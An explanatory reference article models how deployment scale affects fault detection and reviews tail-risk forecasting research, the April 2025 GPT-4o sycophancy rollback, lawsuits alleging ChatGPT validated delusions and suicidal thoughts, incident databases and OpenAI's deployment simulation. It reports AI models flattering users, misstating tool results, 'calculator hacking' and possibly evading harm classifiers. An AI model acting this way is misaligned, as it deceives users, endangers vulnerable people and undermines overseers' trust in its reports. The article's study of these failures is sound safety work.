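# Whether wider AI deployment brings more scrutiny or less

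## How volume changes the chance that a fault is noticed

When an AI system gains users, this changes both how soon somebody reports a given fault and how many times the fault happens before that report. The two are easy to confuse, but they can move in opposite directions. A short calculation, made for this reference, shows when they do. It uses a simple model with illustrative inputs, not measured ones.

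### A constant chance of detection

Suppose that a system takes N actions a day, where an action is one output or step, such as a reply, a command or a code change. A fault, meaning a way of behaving that developers or users would want corrected if they knew of it, appears in a fraction p of those actions. Each time it appears, someone recognises and reports it with probability d, the detection probability. The fault then occurs Np times on an average day, and

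expected reports per day = N × p × d.

The expected wait from release to the first report is the reciprocal, 1/(Npd) days, which shrinks as N grows. But the expected number of occurrences up to and including the first report is 1/d regardless of N, because each occurrence independently has a chance d of producing a report.

Suppose a fault appears once in 10 million actions and each occurrence has a 1% chance of being detected. At 1 million actions a day, the fault occurs once every ten days, and the first report takes about 1,000 days. At 1 billion actions a day, it occurs 100 times a day, and the first report takes about one day. In both cases, the fault occurs about 100 times before it is reported. The larger deployment gets its first report a thousand times sooner, and until then its users are no worse off than the smaller deployment's.

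This result depends on d staying at 1% while volume grows a thousandfold. That is plausible where users check the output they receive, since each new user adds another person checking. It is much less plausible where a team of fixed size reads samples from a log.

### Review capacity that lags behind volume

Suppose a team examines 1 million randomly chosen actions a day and recognises half of the faults it sees. If the deployment produces 1 million actions a day, the team examines them all, and d, the chance that a given occurrence of the fault is noticed, is one half. At 1 billion actions a day, the team examines one in 1,000, and d falls to 1 in 2,000. If the fault occurs once in 10 million actions, the team sees it once in ten days on average at either volume, so the first report takes about 20 days. By then the fault has occurred about 2 times in the small deployment and about 2,000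 times in the large one.

Most real review probably falls between a constant d and a constant capacity. The review exponent, a, is 1 if capacity keeps pace with volume and 0 if it does not grow. If capacity grows in proportion to N^a, the share of actions examined, and with it d, changes as N^(a−1). The two formulas above then imply that reports per day grow as N^a and occurrences before the first report grow as N^(1−a).

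The table shows this for the team just described, after its volume has grown from 1 million to 1 billion actions a day. At 1 million a day, the wait was 20 days and the fault occurred twice.

| Review exponent | Actions examined a day | Wait for first report | Occurrences up to first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 20 days | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | about 32 million | about 15 hours | about 63 |
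| 1 | 1 billion | about 29 minutes | 2 |

In the middle row, the wait has dropped from 20 days to 15 hours, which supports the view that wide use exposes faults, but occurrences have risen from 2 to 63, which supports the view that wide use outruns oversight. Both views are right for any exponent between 0 and 1, because total scrutiny rises with use while scrutiny per action falls. An exponent above 1 is also possible, if a famous product attracts researchers and journalists out of proportion to its use, and then both quantities rise. If a company cuts its review staff while use expands, both fall. The exponent has to be measured, and code review is one area with the records to do so.

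When several channels of scrutiny operate at once, their reports add up, and at high volume most reports come from the channel with the largest exponent. In the two examples, the team produces 50 times as many reports as users who notice 1% of occurrences when there are 1 million actions a day, but at 1 billion the users produce 20 times as many as the team. Where a developer's reports come from at a small scale is therefore a poor guide to where they will come from later.

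Random sampling is a pessimistic assumption for the team. If a filter makes the fault 100 times as common among the examined actions as among all actions, the 2,000 occurrences fall to 20. But the filter has to detect some sign of the fault, which is harder for faults that nobody has yet described.

Other simplifications make the large deployment look better than it is. A reported fault can keep occurring until it is repaired. If the repair takes a week, the fault occurs another 700 times at 1 billion actions a day, compared with less than once on average at 1 million. More review can't eliminate these occurrences, because they depend on the speed of the repair. Developers may also want several reports before they act, and waiting for k reports multiplies the expected occurrences by k. They have some reason to wait, because if the team wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, it raises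 about 2,000 false alarms for every correct report of this fault. That ratio is no better at high volume than at low.

### Recurring faults and irreversible actions

The first report of a fault is valuable because the developer can then retrain the model, block the behaviour or withdraw the product, which spares everyone who would have met the fault later. If the fault causes an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a database or making a payment that nobody can recall, the report comes too late for the person affected, though it may still protect the next one. If even one such event would be intolerable, the chance that it happens at all is what matters.

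If a system has a probability p of committing a fault on each action, the chance that it does so at least once in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This chance rises with volume, regardless of how good later detection is. If p is one in 10 billion, a system that takes 1 million actions a day has about a 3.6% chance of committing the fault within a year. A system that takes 1 billion actions a day would commit it about 36 times a year on average, with the first expected after about ten days.

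Only a check before the action runs can help here, and it helps in proportion to the share of actions it covers. A check on every action that stops half of the dangerous ones leaves about 18 of the 36. A check with the same success rate but a capacity of 1 million randomly chosen actions a day would stop one dangerous action roughly every 55 years. For irreversible actions, an exponent below 1 means that protection declines as use grows, and faster discovery does not offset the loss.

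Even rates this low can matter when the number of queries is large. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and produces a harmful output once in a million queries, which averages one harmful output a day. (The chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63%, since some days have none and others several.) The paper also notes that people now send language models billions of queries a day, so the larger volume in the examples above is realistic.

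### What a clean record shows

When tests have found no fault, the rule of three estimates how common the fault could still be. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n, where p is the event's rate, and this chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Any higher rate would produce at least one event in more than 95% of sets of n trials.

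A clean test of 1 million actions thus limits the rate to about 3 in a million, which at 1 billion actions a day still allows up to 3,000 occurrences daily. The fault in the worked examples, at one in 10 million, would go unseen in such a test about nine times in ten. Lowering the limit to that rate would take 30 million clean trials. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate method, replaying real conversations with a new model. Its preregistered detection threshold was about 0.003%, or 30,000 occurrences in a billion replies.

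The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the situations the system will meet in use, and that the tester recognises every fault that occurs. Medical researchers have long dealt with the last assumption. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for judging evidence on the side effects of treatments, raises two questions about any claim of zero events: how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary: having more people report no burglary narrows the range only if their reports are truthful.

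If testers or users report each occurrence of a fault with probability d, n actions without a report limit the fault's rate to about 3/(nd), again by this reference's own arithmetic. Multiplying by n gives the number of occurrences that could have gone unreported, which is about 3/d, so volume cancels out here too. If d is 1%, a record without a single report is compatible with about 300 occurrences, whether the system has taken a million actions or a billion. For the fixed team at the larger volume, where d is 1 in 2,000, it is compatible with about 6,000. A long clean record shows that a fault is rare per action, but the fault may still have happened many times, and for harmful faults people may care about the count.

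All this requires some idea of d, and usually nobody has one. Drug regulators have the same problem once a medicine is on sale, because doctors and patients choose whether to report side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance is that companies should not derive the frequency of a side effect from the rate of these spontaneous reports, and should instead apply the rule of three to trial data. The rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the paper acknowledges that using it can make a side effect that never appeared in the trials look more frequent than it is.

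### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

The rule of three treats each trial as a yes or no. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) draws more information from each test, and later papers on forecasting at deployment scale build on its method. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Because a language model samples its answers at random, a query it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The paper therefore uses a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour being studied. This probability can be small without being zero, and it measures how close a query came to causing a failure even when no failure occurred.

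From these probabilities follows the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of the n queries. Ten thousand queries with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each give an aggregate risk of 63%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data, with high aggregate risk in cases where no single query was likely to succeed.

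The tail is hard to forecast because a deployment of a million queries will probably contain a one-in-a-million query that the evaluation lacked. Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. For each score, they calculated the share of queries that exceed it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, gives some reason to expect the logarithm of this share to fall along a straight line at the high end, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extended it. With 1,000 evaluation queries, for instance, the fitted line runs from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and its extension predicts the score at the top 0.001%, the level that a deployment of 100,000 queries should reach.

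To test the method, the researchers asked for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but is only a rough proxy for the probability of a useful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among all deployment queries, and 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. The 72% figure covers four models, with evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000.

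These results are respectable for such a long extrapolation, but the misses were large. The average error for worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average and the 72% above cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term, which is nearer to what a developer would want to know. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecast correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

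Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They fitted the line to only ten data points, so it is sensitive to chance in sampling, and the evaluation may be too small to reach the true tail. They assumed that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, although real attackers adapt and users find new applications. Their simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluations, far short of billions of queries. The method is also limited as evidence about scrutiny, because it forecasts how often a behaviour will occur but not whether anyone will notice, and so informs p but not d. It also requires the behaviour to be defined in advance, precisely enough for a program to score.

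### Later tests and extensions

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports the most direct test of the forecast so far. The test used the 85,601 distinct English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real users' chatbot conversations. The behaviour being forecast was a reply that begins with an offensive word. The forecast from 44 prompts was too low for all eleven open models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model did worst, the true worst-case probability was between 5 and 246 times the median forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

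Their explanation requires the tail to stay straight out to the deployment's size and the evaluation to contain the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. The second condition fails easily. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt type that occurs once in 100 million prompts. An evaluation of a million prompts will almost certainly miss it, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred cases. A line drawn through the evaluation scores doesn't reflect those cases. The same problem applies to faults that depend on rare conditions.

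This result is limited because it rests on 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, its score concerns a single word, and the factors come from each model's least favourable setting. Elsewhere in the same paper, forecasts for 50,000 prompts based on 5,000 were too high on average for four of five scores. This suggests that the method can err badly in either direction and that a developer cannot tell which from the evaluation alone. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its tail becomes easier to extrapolate. On the toxic prompts, a light version of this training cut the squared error of a small model's forecasts by a factor of 3.2.

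Other researchers have worked on the inputs to the forecast. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer, whereas Jones and colleagues had mostly estimated the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the samples to estimate the original model's rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another estimator whose results could be used in the same forecast.

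A single answer reveals little about whether a model can respond harmfully to a request. On 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when Angell and colleagues took only its most likely reply. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% had produced at least one. Innocent-looking rewording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer to a request by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues then predicted the worst case on unseen queries with good accuracy, though under easy conditions. They divided 25 paraphrases of each request at random, so the "unseen" queries were largely rewordings of familiar ones, and the simulated deployment was little more than twice the size of the evaluation.

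Researchers can also estimate the rate of a rare event without waiting for it to occur by chance. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) split a one-in-a-million event into six successive one-in-ten events, each common enough to measure. They estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies, using as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that searches for failure-prone inputs and estimates error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. By this report's calculation, random sampling would need about 100 million trials to match that precision at the lower rate.

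All these estimates depend on a program that classifies whether an output shows the fault. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such programs make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with what its developers intended, could produce harm that the program does not detect. The estimated rate would then be too low, and more samples would make it more precise without correcting the error.

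## What large numbers of users notice and what they miss

The calculations above take the detection probability d as given, but for ordinary users it depends heavily on the kind of fault. There are examples near both ends of the range from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In April 2025, a fault in its behaviour came to light within about three days of release. Lawsuits filed months later allege that other conversations with ChatGPT fed delusions or encouraged suicide. In several of those cases, nobody else seems to have known what the user was discussing until the harm had happened.

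### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a day-by-day account of a faulty update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The release began on Thursday 24 April and ended on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the behaviour fell short of what they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

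The detection lag was therefore about three days, and OpenAI had removed the update after about five. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a large share of them probably encountered the fault before the rollback. The simple model predicts this combination of a short detection lag and a very large number of occurrences for a common fault in a large deployment. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not publicised it, so users recognised it largely without prompting.

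Several rounds of testing had failed to stop the release. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions before any user sees it, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically, although the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI was also researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made this work part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users and did not cover flattering replies to well-meaning ones.

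The next check was an A/B test, in which a small share of users receives the new model and the company compares their responses with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of usage. The people in the test seemed to like the new model. But these measures barely detected sycophancy (their d was close to zero), because people often like replies that agree with them. A larger test would have measured the same preference more precisely without detecting sycophancy any better.

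Expert testers came closer to identifying the model's sycophancy. After talking with the model, some told colleagues that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

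The same kind of user rating had probably helped cause the fault. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

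Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a plain answer on the main training signal but two points higher on user approval. Training favours the plain answer if approval has less than half the weight of the main signal, and the flattering answer if it has more. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the direction of training, even if no single signal is obviously wrong.

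Once a developer trains a model on user ratings, good ratings are no longer independent evidence that the model behaves well, because the model has learned to get them. In April 2025, the ratings contributed to the fault and then helped the model pass. Complaints after release were more informative, probably because people were judging the model's general manner over many conversations and could compare their experiences. OpenAI's first statement thanked everyone who had spoken up.

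OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and consider an early testing phase for volunteers. It also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

### Harm in long private conversations

Complaints about GPT-4o's tendency to agree with people continued after OpenAI rolled back the update. The model stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*, and several lawsuits concern conversations after the rollback.

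The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character Technologies, a maker of companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* recounts that a federal court let her main claims proceed in May 2025, and that the parties later settled before the court had considered the merits. Rolling Stone published an investigation of delusions among ChatGPT users in May 2025, and the New York Times published one in June, nearly two years after Østergaard had raised the possibility in print.

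OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures cover people in apparent distress and do not show how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped. Rates this low help explain why an A/B test would miss a problem of this kind. Among 10,000 participants, about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, too few to move an average rating.

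Lawsuits have since become the main public source on individual cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm at least partly to misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. More suits followed in November. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a motion of 14 November 2025 that asked the California courts to handle eight cases together, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By February 2026 there were twelve cases, and the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that they be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

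The number of lawsuits against OpenAI kept growing through 2026. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. One of the private suits concerned the collection of children's data rather than harm from conversations. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reported that dozens of private plaintiffs were by then suing OpenAI over suicides, mental health crises or violence. It added that the allegations in the states' suits had not been established in court. The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court at the start of December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared.

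The complaints give only the plaintiffs' side, but they suggest why this kind of harm is slow to surface. One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His parents say he had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, for homework and hobbies, before he began asking it about Stoic philosophy in January 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that over the next three months the chatbot steered him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. They say that on 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, that he died 23 days later, and that nobody had alerted them.

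His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Only someone who reads the transcripts together would notice such a pattern. A single reply about Greek ethics would look harmless to almost any reviewer, and perhaps to the user.

In other cases the user had no reason to see a fault. A 34-year-old man with bipolar disorder sued on 1 July 2026 over conversations he had during 2025. According to The Straits Times, he says the chatbot endorsed his belief that he was Jesus Christ during a delusion that lasted for weeks and ended in a suicide attempt. A delusional person is unlikely to report a reply for agreeing with the delusion. He also sued at least six months after the conversations, when GPT-4o was no longer available.

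Sometimes the person harmed never took part in the conversation. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself. Lawsuits on behalf of both estates allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let the suit for his estate continue alongside the one for hers, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Whatever the courts conclude about the cause, a third party in his mother's position cannot rate the chatbot's responses.

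Even complete transcripts might leave the cause of a death uncertain. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, based on World Health Organization figures. At that rate, about 45,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. The true baseline for ChatGPT's users is probably different, since their ages and countries differ from the world average. If the chatbot raised the number by 1%, 450 more people would die each year, and it would be very hard to tell whether any particular death was one of them. A 1% decrease would mean 450 fewer deaths, which no one would report. Individual reports can show that a chatbot gave dangerous replies, but measuring its overall effect on suicide requires a comparison with similar people who did not use it.

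### What makes a fault visible to users

Users tend to expose a fault quickly when many of them meet it at about the same time, dislike it, and can show it to others. The April update fully met the first and third conditions and partly met the second. Individual replies were pleasant enough to earn good ratings, but people objected to the general manner. They noticed it because it had changed within a day or two and they could compare it with the recent version. If OpenAI had made the same change in small steps over a year, users might well have taken much longer to object.

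An even clearer case occurred in July 2025 with Grok, the chatbot xAI built into the social network X. After an update relaxed its safety filters, Grok produced antisemitic text and praised Adolf Hitler. Screenshots spread across the platform within hours, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. xAI removed the content and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. People who had never used Grok could see the fault from a single screenshot, and hardly anyone needed it explained.

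The conversations in the lawsuits lack nearly all of these features. They make up a small share of all use, users often welcome them at the time, and they happen to different people in different months. The evidence may be hundreds of pages long, and a family has good reason to keep it private. More users produce more such conversations and so more reports, but each report looks to the developer like an isolated, disputed case. A developer that waits for several similar reports before acting also needs someone to collect them and recognise that they are similar.

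Reporters and lawyers have done much of this collecting. Bernard and Hendrix note that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before they added four more in October 2026. A family that reads about an earlier case may go back to a relative's chat history and see it differently. The growth in lawsuits during 2026 is therefore probably due partly to better recognition of such cases, and we cannot infer from it that the chatbot was becoming more dangerous. Many of the suits also concern older models.

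### What incident collections show

Several organisations try to count AI failures across the whole industry. At the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, human editors review submissions about cases where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

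That average amounts to about 3,900 incidents a year, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. The gap is mainly due to how the two collections are compiled. Human editors produce better records but add them slowly, and their selection leans towards English-language media and highly visible events. Our World in Data cautions in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that editors also add incidents to past years, so the database's 2025 total may still rise.

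Use has also grown quickly. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years and that 88% of organisations had adopted AI. Neither figure measures the number of actions, which is needed to calculate scrutiny per action. The number of ChatGPT users is a crude substitute. OpenAI announced about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and about 800 million in October 2025, an increase of roughly 170%. The AI Incident Database's annual count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. On these numbers, recorded incidents per ChatGPT user fell by about 40%.

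This decline could reflect safer systems, weaker reporting, or both, because the ratio of reports to volume is p × d in the earlier notation. If d stayed the same, systems became about 40% less faulty. If p stayed the same, the whole decline came from weaker reporting, and the implied review exponent is about 0.45, close to the middle row of the earlier table. Any mixture of the two fits equally well.

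There is reason to expect some of both. Developers fix faults that people report, which may make later models safer. But editors have limited time, and a chatbot error that was news in 2023 may be too familiar to interest a newspaper in 2026. The calculation also compares one company's users with incidents from every kind of AI system, so neither the 40% nor the 0.45 deserves much weight by itself.

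Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links the rising totals to wider exposure, as more cases enter public records when deployment expands, so the rise does not prove that AI systems are getting worse. Many entries are also not faults in the sense used here, since the system may have done exactly what its user wanted. Stanford HAI's examples include deepfake videos in which fraudsters impersonated a Chinese actor, and copies of a bankrupt retailer's website that took shoppers' money. Such collections also count each event once, whether it involves one person or millions, so an update like GPT-4o's would count as a single incident.

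Surveys of organisations don't depend on news coverage, but their results can also be hard to interpret. In a survey that Stanford HAI conducted with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024. Among those that did, the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The affected organisations may have had more failures, or they may have become better at noticing them.

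Better records would require mandatory reporting and some measure of use to compare with the incident counts. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) observed that AI incidents reached the public record only through voluntary programmes, which were less comprehensive than the mandatory, government-backed systems of other industries. They pointed to the monitoring of medicines as one model. Drug safety researchers have also measured how much voluntary reporting misses.

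### What drug safety has measured

A medicine typically reaches the market after trials in a few thousand patients. Suppose it causes a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients would have no cases about 74% of the time, and by the rule of three, finding no cases would exclude only rates above one in 1,000. If a million people then take the medicine, about 100 will have the reaction. Reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients can reveal it even if most cases go unreported. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* describes such spontaneous reports as central to drug monitoring in many countries, because they can detect rare and unexpected reactions that trials may not show.

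*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had an estimate of the true number of reactions from an intensive method of data collection, which the review compared with the number in the official reporting system. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At the median, d was about 0.06, so about six of the 100 reactions in the example above would be reported, and each report stood for about 17 reactions. Across the middle half of the studies, each report stood for between 6 and 50 reactions.

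The evidence is mixed on whether serious harm is reported much more reliably. In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals it remained at 95% even for serious reactions. Across 19 studies of particular combinations of a drug and a known serious reaction, the median was 85%.

Later and more specific figures vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national monitoring programme. It also cites an Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward* found formal reports for 2 of 146 reactions. The median of 94% therefore indicates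 the general level reasonably well but can be far off for a particular setting, so dividing a count by a standard d is an unreliable way to correct it.

Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. In Ghana, reports of adverse drug reactions rose from 13 per million people in 2012 to 126 in 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation of one district's surveillance. Medicines are unlikely to have become ten times as harmful in six years, so better reporting is a more plausible explanation for most of the increase. It could also explain part of the rise in reported AI incidents.

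Spontaneous reports work best for reactions that are otherwise rare, because even a few cases of an unusual skin disease will get a doctor's attention. They work badly when a drug slightly raises the risk of something common. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was sold for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a controlled trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common among older patients anyway, so no single case looked suspicious. The possible effect of chatbots on suicide and psychosis resembles this second kind of harm. Wide use would reveal it only if somebody compared users with non-users, or compared people who had received different versions of a model.

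Chatbot users may well be worse than doctors at reporting problems. Clinicians have training, official forms and in some countries a legal duty to report, yet *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still describes under-reporting as a major limitation of the voluntary system. A chatbot user usually has no professional to connect a change in mood or belief with the product. But AI developers have one large advantage over drug makers, who have no record of what happened in each patient's body. A chatbot's developer often has a transcript of the whole conversation and can search it without waiting for a complaint.

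## What developers learn from their own traffic

Developers search their transcripts mainly to test the next model on actual requests and to find users who are abusing the current one. Wide use should help with both because it produces more examples of rare requests. If a kind of request turns up once in 100,000 conversations, a product with 10,000 conversations a month will receive one about every ten months, while a product with 10 million will receive about a hundred every month.

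### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment Simulation is OpenAI's method of testing models on past traffic. In June 2026, OpenAI published a summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, alongside the full paper by Williams and colleagues.

The method starts with recent conversations between users and an existing model. OpenAI removes account details and identifying information, samples user messages at random, and deletes everything after each one, including the old model's reply. An unreleased candidate model then writes a new reply to the same history. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described before. For known kinds, a language model with fixed instructions grades each reply, and the share it flags becomes the forecast rate for that behaviour after release. Once the new model is public,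 OpenAI applies the same graders to real conversations and compares the observed rate with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered only the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine included lying about a tool's results.

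The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, which by its account was before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The published forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcome, but not all of them were made before release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

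### How accurate the forecasts were

The median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. OpenAI also tested whether the simulation correctly predicted if a behaviour would become more or less common. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* highlights a 92% success rate, which comes from those 13 cases.

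Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 took much less work than the simulation and did about as well across all 20 behaviours. The researchers had predicted that the simulation would do better, but it did so only for some behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A developer learns which rates have changed only after the release, so it can't know in advance when to trust the simulation over the old figures.

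The table gives some of the forecasts, as occurrences per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
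| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that false claims about tools would triple, but its forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and they found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that without those differences the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

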